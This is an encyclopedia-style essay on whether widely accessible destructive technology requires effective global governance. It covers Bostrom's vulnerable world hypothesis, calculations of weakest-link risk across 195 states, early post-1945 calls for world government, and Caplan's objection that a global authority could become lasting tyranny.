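# Whether Widely Accessible Destructive Technology Requires Effective Global Governance

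## The question and the terms it uses

A widely accessible destructive technology is one that individuals or small groups could use to cause mass death, with knowledge, materials and tools that many people can get. A state can set up a national regime of laws, licences, monitoring and policing to control such a technology on its own territory, but an epidemic that starts elsewhere can still cross its border. Philosophers, scholars of international relations and researchers on catastrophic risk disagree about whether containing the technology would take effective global governance, meaning a reliable capacity to make every state control it, even when a state believes that doing so is against its interests. The idea goes back at least to the early years of the atomic bomb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts that Albert Einstein called in 1946 for a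 world government with sole control of offensive weapons. Much of the recent debate responds to Nick Bostrom's philosophy paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

### Easy nukes

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb based on that idea turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and some glass.

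Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade his colleagues not to publish he would have to tell them why. Suppose he and Einstein convince President Roosevelt, and Roosevelt manages to close every university physics department. The expelled students and professors would try to guess the reason, and some would guess right. Spies would carry the secret abroad, and even if nothing leaked, physicists in other countries would work it out for themselves. Controlling the ingredients would be no easier. A government could ban glassmaking and confiscate batteries, but it could hardly do away with metal. Bostrom expects nihilists, extortionists and people who are merely curious to destroy many cities. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, some order survives through constant surveillance, police raids on homes and severe punishment (up to execution on the spot) for owning the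 wrong materials. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

Actual nuclear weapons are very different from this, almost entirely because they need fissile material. The physicist Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices, whereas the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Plutonium and enriched uranium are a chokepoint, meaning a scarce material, machine or service that the technology needs and that a few suppliers or states can control. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever had one. Bostrom gives treaties and anti-proliferation work part of the credit for that, but those efforts relied on a chokepoint that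 nobody had deliberately created.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and humanity does not know how to put a ball back once it is drawn. The vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, that the urn contains a black ball. More precisely, it is that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make civilizational devastation "extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition".

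That last phrase is Bostrom's name for the present world order, which he defines by three features:

1. Limited capacity for preventive policing, which means monitoring and intervention that stop a forbidden act before anyone carries it out. States can't make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly condemns the act.
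2. Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems, least of all when vital national security interests are at stake.
3. Diverse motivations. People and states want many different things, a lot of them act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

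"Devastation" has a threshold too: an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. With some eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion. As a share of population, that is more than twice the toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza together. For the economic half of the threshold the nearest comparison is the Great Depression, when world GDP fell by perhaps 15 per cent and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom could have set the bar at human extinction. He sets it lower because he wants to know what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, and he thinks a catastrophe well short of extinction would do. (Somebody who puts a very high value on privacy or national independence might want the bar higher, and would then be discussing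 a somewhat different hypothesis.)

The hypothesis assumes continued technological development and an unchanged world order, so it could be true without civilization being doomed. Bostrom calls its truth an open question, but says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, capabilities that make ruin near-inevitable are extremely unlikely to arrive, even if governance stays as it is. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum and complains that many technology enthusiasts assume the friendly end without arguing for it.

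Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types:

- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.
- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors, usually states, have the means to devastate civilization and face incentives to use them.
- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): a great many actors each have a reason to do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up to devastation.
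- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who meant no harm set off the disaster by accident.

Type-1 vulnerabilities are the main concern where destructive technology is widely accessible. The more damage each use does, the harder the technology can be to make or use and still create such a vulnerability. Bostrom imagines a semi-skilled team of five who need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes. That might not amount to a civilizational vulnerability, since most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead spend the year making a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, one success anywhere would be enough, and he thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. If a bomb is easy to make but destroys only one city, devastation takes hundreds of attackers, though they needn't coordinate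 or even know of one another. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, which would mean over eight thousand people worldwide. Much depends on that figure, which is a guess about human nature rather than a measurement.

The hypothesis differs from the question in two ways. First, a technology that let a small group kill a million people would count as widely accessible and destructive even if it did not threaten 15 per cent of humanity, so a person can reject the hypothesis and still worry about the technology. Second, the direct remedy for a Type-1 vulnerability is preventive policing, which states do at home. Global governance matters indirectly, because some states may be unwilling or unable to do that policing.

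### Five levels of global governance

"Global governance" has several meanings. The international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, uses it for collective organization "without coercion", mostly networks of national officials who share information and harmonize rules. Bostrom means a capacity that works even when states have very strong reasons to cheat on agreements or refuse to sign them. The arrangements people mean by the term fall into roughly five levels, ordered by how much power they place over individual states.

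1. Shared norms. States and scientists regard certain conduct as out of bounds, and the only sanction is other people's disapproval. The taboo on biological weapons is a norm of this kind.
2. A treaty without inspection. States bind themselves in law, but no outside body has the right to check. The Biological Weapons Convention works this way.
3. A treaty with inspection and penalties. Inspectors visit, and a state caught cheating pays some price. This level and the one before it are both treaty regimes, agreements among sovereign states which a state may decline to join or may leave.
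4. Enforcement by a dominant power or coalition. One state or a group of states compels the others, with or without a treaty. As far as the vulnerable world hypothesis goes, Bostrom says, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that in an emergency it could impose a solution on everyone else.
5. A global authority. An institution above states has the standing power to inspect them and to compel them.

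A world state goes further. The political scientist Alexander Wendt defines it as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. The legal scholar Richard Falk holds that a world government has at minimum compulsory third-party settlement of all disputes, complete disarmament of states, a global legislature with enforcement behind it, and some centralized leadership. A global authority could have much less power than this. It might govern only a single technology and leave taxes, schools, courts and armies to states. Bostrom states explicitly that his argument supports only the capacity to solve coordination problems in which failure would mean devastation. The philosopher Thomas Pogge has proposed a similar division, in which central bodies hold final authority over some matters and states over others.

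The distinction between global governance and world government may not fully hold in practice. One option Bostrom mentions for nuclear weapons is a global institution that keeps its own arsenal in case a state tries to rearm, which is already close to what Einstein wanted in 1946. A dominant power could also become a world government without any founding document. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on very rapid growth driven by AI, describes a country or coalition so much stronger than the rest of the world combined that it becomes the de facto world government.

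The term "effective global governance" describes a result, in which every state controls the technology, willingly or not. The five levels describe arrangements that might or might not produce that result. The definition doesn't exclude even shared norms, though they look too weak. Bostrom (2005) points out in *What is a Singleton?* that a moral code could in principle coordinate the whole world if everyone benefited from following it and enforcing it on others. So a person can think effective global governance is indispensable and still oppose a global authority, hoping instead for a coalition or for a treaty that no state could leave without serious harm to itself.

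### Three readings of "requires"

People who say that the technology requires effective global governance, and people who deny it, are quite often talking about different claims.

One is a claim of specific necessity, that nothing less than effective global governance would work against a particular technology. Whether that is true depends on practical details, such as whether there is a chokepoint, how long preparations take and whether anyone can see them, and whether there is a defence such as a vaccine or filter. Bostrom makes such a claim about a biotechnology so powerful that one malicious use could start a pandemic and kill billions. The same claim would be much harder to defend for uranium enrichment, which requires large plants and scarce materials.

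General necessity is the claim that, without effective global governance, the world has no all-purpose protection against technologies that nobody has invented yet. Bostrom's main conclusion is of this kind. He is willing to recommend narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories or limiting made-to-order DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies, but he warns that they cover only some scenarios and perhaps only for a time. General necessity could be true even if specific necessity were false of every existing technology, so an opponent can't refute it by pointing to a treaty that worked. The better reply is that no arrangement offers all-purpose protection, or that nobody needs it because the dangerous technologies will be few and visible in advance.

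Overall justification is the claim that effective global governance would be worth having after counting all the costs, including the danger of tyranny. Neither kind of necessity establishes this, since someone could agree that only a global authority would stop some future weapon and still prefer to risk the weapon. Someone could also want a global authority because it might prevent ordinary wars, without thinking it necessary for anything. Bostrom claims only that there is a reason in favour of global governance, whose strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He leaves weighing it against other reasons to further work.

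Readers have both overstated and understated these claims. Some of the press coverage said Bostrom recommended total surveillance. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends him by saying that he calls mass surveillance necessary only given the pandemic technology just described. That is fair to the passage in question but not to the whole paper, which also says that general protection against Type-1 technologies would need real-time worldwide surveillance. Bostrom therefore claims that surveillance is necessary both in that specific case and for general protection, but he leaves open whether it would be justified overall.

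Effective global governance could be necessary without being sufficient. A global authority that could compel every government would still not stop a lone attacker in a country whose police didn't know what he was doing. For most vulnerabilities, Bostrom's remedy combines effective global governance with preventive policing.

### The main positions

Bostrom holds that general protection requires effective global governance, partly because a single permissive state, one that cannot or will not control the technology effectively, might undo the controls of all the others. Kant feared that a universal monarchy would end in "the graveyard of freedom", and John Rawls followed him in rejecting a world government. Their successors in this debate warn of a lasting tyranny, meaning oppressive rule that no force inside or outside it could end for a very long time. Hobson and Corry, in *Existential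 security* (2023), suspect that emergency measures in the name of humanity would serve the interests of whoever was already powerful. The political theorist Daniel Deudney, who once argued that nuclear weapons push states towards a common power, now favours regimes of mutual restraint without a hierarchy above the states. Many realists in international relations consider the whole discussion pointless because states guard their sovereignty too jealously ever to create a global authority.

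Others would rather focus on the technology or on the people who might misuse it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers whether defensive technologies could block every weapon of mass destruction, and is pessimistic. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2025), proposes mapping dangerous technologies before anyone invents them. He also proposes shrinking the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarianism, which he believes creates much of it. Nielsen takes the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously but finds Bostrom's remedy extreme. He suspects there are other solutions, though he doesn't yet know which is most promising.

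## The case for a global authority: one permissive state is enough

A state with excellent police can protect its people from its own criminals. It can't protect them from an epidemic that somebody deliberately starts in a country without effective controls. Bostrom gives the most developed argument that this would call for worldwide compulsion. He never sets it out step by step, but it amounts to five premises:

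1. One person or a small group can use the technology to do enormous harm.
2. No threat of punishment will deter some of the people who might do so.
3. Those people can work wherever controls are weakest.
4. The harm crosses borders.
5. Left to themselves, some states will refuse to impose adequate controls or will be unable to.

If all five hold, everyone's safety depends on the state with the weakest controls. Economists call this kind of benefit a weakest-link good, because the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets. The usual example is a dike around a low-lying island, where the sea comes in at the lowest stretch no matter how high the other stretches are.

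Bostrom's main reason for thinking that some people cannot be deterred is that the world's population is so large. Any randomly chosen person has a tiny chance of wanting to destroy a city, out of ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity, so among billions of people, some are likely to want to. He also points to two organizations, Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda, that sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Malicious hackers, some of whom have shut down city services for ransom, are a looser comparison, and Bostrom admits that far fewer people would set off a nuclear bomb than would hack a city's computers.

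The third premise concerns displacement, the movement of dangerous activity from controlled states to permissive ones. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States began vetting staff who handle dangerous pathogens. Bostrom says in a footnote that there is no equivalent global system, so bad actors could "shop around" for laxer rules. He gives no example of anyone who did, and how many would is disputable. But the argument can hold even if few people move. If one person in a million cannot be deterred, a permissive state of 50 million people has about fifty of its own.

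How easily harm crosses borders depends on the weapon. A contagious pathogen spreads by itself, but somebody has to carry a bomb, so other countries have a chance to stop it at a port or border. The argument is therefore strongest for weapons that spread by themselves, including Bostrom's own example.

In Bostrom's pandemic case, where one release could kill billions, every state would need to prevent misuse with virtually perfect reliability, through continuous surveillance of its citizens or something equally effective. A state might refuse because it values personal freedom or because its constitution guarantees a right to privacy. Bostrom calls such a state "a delinquent member of the international community". Even if it is admirably run in other respects, he considers it similar to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, except that it puts the rest of the world in far greater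 danger.

A state can be permissive out of principle, and many readers may share that principle. Bostrom says other states would have grounds for complaint, but complaints would not prevent a pandemic, so the argument concludes that states must be compelled. An ordinary treaty binds only the states that join it and stay in. The state that most needs controlling may never sign, and penalties imposed after a pandemic has begun come too late to prevent it. People who find this argument persuasive want a global authority, but its premises show only that someone must be able to compel every state. A coalition or a single dominant power could also do this.

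### Why narrower measures are not enough

Nobody would need to compel states if a milder measure could stop attackers everywhere. Bostrom considers several such measures and accepts that most would help in particular cases, but he rejects each as a general solution.

Secrecy fails because other people make the same discovery, and any one of them can publish it. If many scientists each have a small independent chance of releasing a dangerous result, the chance that at least one will release it approaches certainty as their number grows. An author rejected by one journal can try another or use a personal web page. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Scientists' debate over whether to withhold certain avian flu results may have drawn more attention to them than quiet publication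 would have. Bostrom concedes that this record may be skewed, since a successful suppression would leave no public trace.

Restricting materials works well when there is a chokepoint, but it does nothing when the ingredients are already everywhere, like the glass and batteries in the "easy nukes" scenario. Chokepoints can also weaken over time. Bostrom would discourage research on laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium, because any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant makes a bomb programme easier to start and to hide.

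Deterrence is useful, but it can't stop people who are willing to die or go to prison, even if they are certain to be caught. Caution is also limited, because a careful laboratory can't protect anyone from a careless one that gets the same technology next. A risk assessment reduces risk only if somebody acts on it.

Bostrom thinks the world can't realistically avoid inventing such a weapon by stopping invention everywhere, and that permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, such as systems that detect outbreaks early. This can buy time, but it isn't a lasting solution if defence remains much harder than attack.

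Shrinking the apocalyptic residual, as Ćirković hopes to do, may reduce the risk only slightly. Suppose a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people. Bostrom suggests that, for all anyone knows in advance, the true figure is about as likely to be one million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is then uncertain by several factors of ten, and halving the number of willing attackers matters only if the number needed falls between the old total and the new one. A halving covers about three-tenths of one factor of ten. If the uncertainty spans three to six factors of ten, halving removes roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the risk, which is the range Bostrom gives. This estimate treats each factor of ten as equally likely, which he offers as a reasonable starting assumption rather than a finding.

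Screening can do more while a technology is new. For the first few years, the technology might work only for trained biologists in a particular type of laboratory, and vetting them could make a real difference. Once amateurs can use it, vetting those biologists no longer covers everyone who could misuse it.

### The High-tech Panopticon

The measure that Bostrom thinks does generalize is preventive policing. Whether states could intercept every attacker in time depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from legitimate work. (Someone growing bacteria for a vaccine may look much like someone growing them for a weapon.)

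Bostrom describes an extreme version, which he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where an officer watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors already cover the space. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, and further monitoring of the officers is meant to prevent abuse. Bostrom says in a note that he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the full range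 of uses such a system could have.

He calculates that monitoring the entire world population would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. He thinks the system might save money, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and cut spending on courts and prisons. The $140 is hypothetical, and he gives no breakdown of it. With 7.7 billion people in 2019, the total would have been about $1.1 trillion. That was under 1 per cent of world GDP adjusted for price differences between countries, and slightly over 1 per cent at market exchange rates. In the poorest countries, where GDP per head is only a few hundred dollars, $140 a person would take a large part of the national income. Some states would therefore be permissive because they couldn't afford monitoring, and someone else would have to fund their systems as well as demand them.

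Bostrom also considers cruder policies. A frightened government might lock up anyone judged, on unreliable indicators, to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. After a few cities had been ruined, he expects, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If there were eight thousand undeterrable plotters worldwide, that ratio would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. An alternative to prison might be a partial Panopticon, in which only people on a watch list wear tags.

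### A worked example with 195 states

A rough calculation shows how demanding it is to require every state to succeed. The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that states fail independently of one another.

If each of the world's 195 states (the 193 members of the United Nations and its two observer states) had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of failing to prevent a catastrophic attack, each would fail on average once in a thousand years, which is superb policing by ordinary standards. The probability that all 195 would get through a year safely is 0.999^195, or about 82 per cent, so the world would face about an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe each year.

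If each of *n* states fails with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 195 states, keeping that chance to 1 per cent a year requires *p* to be about 0.005 per cent, or one failure per state in roughly 19,000 years. The table adds two cases in which one state is much more likely to fail than the others.

| Yearly chance of failure in each state | World's chance per year | World's chance over ten years |
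|---|---|---|
| 0.1% in all 195 | about 18% | about 86% |
| 0.005% in all 195 | about 1% | about 9% |
| 0.005% in 194, 5% in one | about 6% | about 46% |
| Zero in 194, 5% in one | 5% | about 40% |

In the third row, if the 194 careful states made their own controls perfect, the world's yearly risk would fall only from 6 per cent to 5. Bringing the one permissive state up to their current standard would cut it to 1 per cent. Even a country that cares only about its own citizens would then have good reason to want power over how another country polices itself.

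The 18 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If failures tended to cluster, because one leaked recipe or one faulty monitoring program affected many countries in the same year, the chance of at least one failure in any given year would be lower than 18 per cent for the same national risks. Displacement would also break the independence assumption, since tighter controls in one state would raise the risk in another. Nor is the risk equal across states. Tuvalu, with around ten thousand people, is unlikely to contain as many potential attackers as India. Most importantly, nobody has measured *p* for a technology that does not yet exist, so the calculation shows how quickly small national risks accumulate but not how large they are. Small risks would still accumulate under a global authority, which would have the same 195 territories to police. If it imposed one standard method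 everywhere, a flaw in that method would leave every territory exposed at once.

### When states are the danger

The argument so far has states policing individual attackers, but governments can also have reason to use a weapon themselves. Bostrom's "safe first strike" is the main case. By the mid-1960s each superpower could retaliate even after a surprise nuclear attack, largely because its enemy could not reliably find its missile submarines. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track, if one nuclear explosion could have destroyed other warheads at a much greater distance, and if missile launches had been very hard to detect. Each side could then have struck first and escaped relatively unscathed, or at least believed it could. Each would also have known this about the other, and their mutual fear might have been enough to start a war.

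Domestic policing can't prevent an attack that the government itself orders, and it could even make things worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own populations. Future threats of this kind might come from biological weapons, swarms of killer drones, atomically precise manufacturing or artificial intelligence.

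With effective global governance, he says, the solution becomes trivial. The governing body would forbid every state from using the weapon, order states to dismantle their stocks, and inspect as intrusively as necessary. This part of the case doesn't depend on estimating how many people would like to destroy the world, or on terrorists moving abroad. The difficulty is that the states that need restraining may be the most powerful ones.

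Bostrom takes the Cold War as evidence that such states do not restrain themselves. Although both sides accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, humanity spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms, and decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. But those decades also passed without a nuclear war, and people disagree about how lucky that was. President Kennedy thought the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war had been between one in three and one in two. The prominent international security scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the probability of nuclear war was always very low.

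A technology that small groups can use would create both problems at once, since any government could use it too, including those too poor to afford a nuclear programme.

### The movement for world government after 1945

People were making parts of this argument within two weeks of Hiroshima. The Nation's editorial *Atom Bomb* (1945), published on 18 August, warned that a single nation, "small or large", with the means to make atomic explosives could terrorize others as effectively as the great powers. It predicted that even a "group of men" in command of atomic energy would soon be able to cause widespread annihilation. The magazine already considered the United Nations Charter, signed less than two months earlier, obsolete because the great powers had exempted themselves from its rules. It called for a conference to set up a world government with final control over atomic energy, to which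 every state would surrender an important part of its sovereignty.

On the same day, the philosopher Bertrand Russell published "The Bomb and Civilization" in a Glasgow newspaper. He was working on it three days after Hiroshima, according to the Bertrand Russell Research Centre. Russell wanted an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs, possession of all uranium supplies, and enough armed force to protect them. He called the idea Utopian because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would agree to pool its weapons. His second choice was for the Americans to use their temporary monopoly to force everyone else to disarm, fighting one or two short wars if necessary. Failing that, he hoped that a single power would emerge from the next world war strong enough to keep the peace. Russell continued to support world government for years, and in 1958 he published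 an article titled *Only world government can prevent the war nobody can win*.

Einstein had favoured world government before the bomb, and he thought that atomic energy had only made an old problem more urgent. In *Control of Atomic Bomb* (1945), he guessed that an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity, but that civilization could recover. He proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union found a world government and give it all their military strength. To ease Soviet distrust, he wanted the Soviet Union to write the first draft of the constitution. He feared the tyranny of a world government, but feared another war more. He expected that if states did not create a world government by agreement, one power would eventually win a war and rule everyone by force.

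In *Atomic War or Peace* (1947), he added some details. Member states would keep only local police. The common army would mix soldiers from different countries and station them away from home, as Austria-Hungary had done with its regiments. The authority would deal only with security, if that proved possible. No member could leave, a rule he recognized might lead to civil war.

Unlike the modern argument, Einstein's plans for a world government allowed some countries to stay out. In 1945 he would have let smaller nations do so, because only three countries had great military power. In 1947 he was willing to start without the Soviet Union. Neither exception would be safe with a technology that a handful of people could use anywhere.

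Many of the scientists who built the bomb agreed with him. In November 1945 a group at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project enriched its uranium, called for international control "with teeth in it" and above national sovereignty. Four scientists there wrote to 154 leading figures, mostly American and British, asking for their views on world government, and received more than a hundred replies, according to an archival account in Inkstick. In 1946 the newly founded Federation of American Scientists published *One World or None*, a collection of essays by Einstein, Niels Bohr, Robert Oppenheimer and others. The one-dollar paperback sold a hundred thousand copies.

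The essay in *One World or None* closest to the present question is by the physicist Edward Condon, who worried that saboteurs would hide atomic bombs in American cities before a war. He wrote that twenty thousand tons of TNT could now fit under the counter of a candy store. According to the review in Time's *Science* column, he thought the United States would have to become a tighter police state than any in history to guard against this. Bostrom reached much the same conclusion seven decades later. However, Condon's saboteurs worked for an enemy government, and the movement for world government as a whole mainly feared war between states.

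The United World Federalists, founded in 1947, campaigned to turn the United Nations into a federation with power over armaments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Soviet Union rejected all such Western proposals as attempts to impose American capitalism, and the Cold War made a universal federation unattainable. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy alone, also failed. The Federation of American Scientists later abandoned its founders' conclusion. In the introduction to *Revisiting One World or None* (2007), it judged world government unnecessary for dealing with nuclear dangers and noted that few people thought it desirable for any reason. It also found Condon's discussion of what small groups or even individuals could do "frighteningly relevant".

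Those two judgements are compatible. The world has avoided nuclear war since 1945 without a world government, so the claim that only a world government could prevent one looks much weaker than it did to Russell. But only states have had nuclear weapons in that time, partly because the materials are so scarce, so this record is weaker evidence about a weapon whose materials are easy to get.

### Hughes and Sears

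The sociologist James Hughes revived the case with biology in mind in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* (2008). He thought his audience, people who study catastrophic risks, had a libertarian bias that made them notice the dangers of government and overlook those of anarchy. He pointed out that an atomic plant is relatively easy to detect from space, whereas somebody might make a biological weapon in one small room. He wanted international conventions that would require a licence to use a DNA printer and a location tracker on each machine. He also wanted a standing United Nations army and an Interpol with the powers to hunt down people who break treaties on biological weapons or nanotechnology.

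Hughes's best evidence concerns agreements that nobody enforces. After China tried to conceal the SARS outbreak, the World Health Organization told countries to report outbreaks within 24 hours, but could not make them comply. He found the United Nations' plan for disaster preparedness excellent on paper but equally unenforceable. These examples show that states can ignore even obligations that demand little of them, and it seems reasonable to expect worse compliance when they must monitor their own citizens. Hughes is less convincing when he claims, without giving figures, that having no government in Somalia hurt the average person more than the worst of Stalin's rule hurt the average Soviet citizen. He does acknowledge a problem for his own side, which is that between a quarter and a half of the world's people lived under authoritarian governments, all of which would need seats in any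 representative global body.

National security policy aims to protect the state. In *Existential Security*, the international relations scholar Nathan Sears (2020) argued that this way of thinking could make threats to humanity worse. A government that regards a dangerous technology as a matter of national survival, for example, has a reason to build it before its rivals do. Sears proposed "existential security", a framework for protecting humankind from man-made threats of civilizational collapse or extinction.

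Sears's proposal only partly supports the case for a global authority. He expected national governments as well as global institutions to act on it, and he included mutual restraint among his means of protection, so he was not asking for a world state. He did, however, give a reason to limit what a state may do in the name of its own safety. He took his account of security from a theory about states, in which a threat to survival justifies exceptional measures. Hobson and Corry warn that applying the same logic to the whole planet may bring in the assumption of a global state without any argument for it.

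### How much Bostrom actually concludes

Bostrom calls his conclusion a *pro tanto* reason, one that other reasons may outweigh. He does little more than briefly list the dangers of surveillance and global governance, and he warns readers not to infer from this that the objections are weak. He also allows that his two remedies could interfere with each other, for instance if global coordination made effective national policing less likely.

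A capacity for global governance limited to averting devastation would still have to prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulate the development and use of technologies that could devastate civilization, and manage the worst tragedies of the commons, such as a far more severe form of global warming. It would not need the power to make states cooperate on lesser issues. This argument also doesn't require it to be fully legitimate, which is why Bostrom can accept a single dominant superpower as a substitute for a global institution. Anyone who wants a global authority to be democratic has to argue for that on other grounds.

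Bostrom would start with partial measures in the fields where a dangerous discovery seems most likely. In biotechnology, he suggests better tracking of key materials and equipment, stricter checks on suppliers' customers and better protection for whistleblowers. He would also strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention and have funders ask whether a line of research might lower the skill a bioterrorist needs. Existing governments could do all of this, but he warns that building anything more general could take longer than a sudden discovery would allow.

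## The case against a global authority: it could become a lasting tyranny

An institution that could force every state to control a weapon could also force states to do other things. If it became oppressive, there would be no country outside its reach to overthrow it or take in refugees. The economist Bryan Caplan developed this objection in "The totalitarian threat", his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (ed. Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008). Caplan is writing about a full world government, but he thinks a narrower body could grow into one. His example is a world environmental agency. Environmental rules affect so much of the economy that an agency able to enforce them would end up making many decisions that national governments now make. An agency that had to monitor every amateur biologist might expand in a similar way.

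### How totalitarian regimes have ended

Caplan defines a totalitarian government as one that tries to remake human nature, using terror to turn ordinary self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers. Such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He cites estimates of about 20 million for the Soviet Union, 25 million for Nazi Germany and 65 million for Maoist China, where 30 million people starved in the Great Leap Forward alone. None of the three stayed totalitarian for very long, and Caplan asks whether that was inherent in the system or just luck.

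Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. Hitler had no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did, so Caplan sees every reason to think that a more cautious Hitler would have ruled until he died. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died, and their countries changed because of their successors. Nikita Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. The colleagues who later removed him ended public discussion of the party's "mistakes". But as they aged, they had more and more trouble finding a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to take over, and in 1985 they appointed the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. His moderate reforms escalated, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping won the power struggle after Mao's death in 1976,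 played down Maoist ideology and in effect privatized farming.

Caplan argues that these systems ended because their new leaders, who could have carried on, weren't willing to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He rejects the common explanation that the systems collapsed because they didn't work. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and the reforms began when conditions were comparatively good. A more ruthless party might have prevented the reforms by considering only hard-liners for the top job or, in Mao's case, by having Deng killed.

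Caplan thinks the successors softened mainly because freer countries existed next door. People there were obviously richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this because they travelled. A regime can shut out the world, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but totalitarian states are bad at innovation. One that borrows nothing from abroad will eventually fall so far behind that foreigners can remove it at little risk to themselves.

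### A state with no neighbours

A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it survive, because a rule against all change is easier to follow than a rule against only the changes that threaten the regime.

The remaining problem is succession, which Caplan thinks technology might solve. He doesn't expect better surveillance to make much difference. After Stalin, the Soviet authorities kept the population in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, while the real danger to the system came from secret sceptics inside the party. He worries more about brain scans that could detect sceptics, genetic tests that could keep independent-minded people out of the party, drugs that make people docile, and medicine that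 could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. If he is right, the High-tech Panopticon would make a revolt much harder to organize, but it wouldn't stop a future leader from privately losing faith in the system.

Caplan also applies the argument to dangerous weapons. The writer Robert Wright had asked whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, which international inspectors might occasionally search for anthrax, or over their lives. Caplan calls this best-case thinking. He argues that totalitarian movements have always claimed that some grave danger justified great sacrifices, and that fear of a man-made pandemic could serve very well as such a justification. He concedes that a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without decisive action, but he believes few of the problems people once called intolerable turned out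 to be so.

A totalitarian world government might also be bad at preventing the catastrophe that justified it. People who live in fear don't pass bad news to their superiors, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. On the other hand, Stalin built an atomic bomb quickly once he made it a priority. Caplan concludes that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee a disaster but in some ways better equipped to deal with one they take seriously. A government that noticed the danger of an engineered pandemic late would have little chance to use that strength.

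### The 5 per cent estimate

Caplan gives a probability of 5 per cent that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He also says how that estimate would change if he learned certain things about the future.

| What Caplan supposes | His probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond what he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
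| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in a thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

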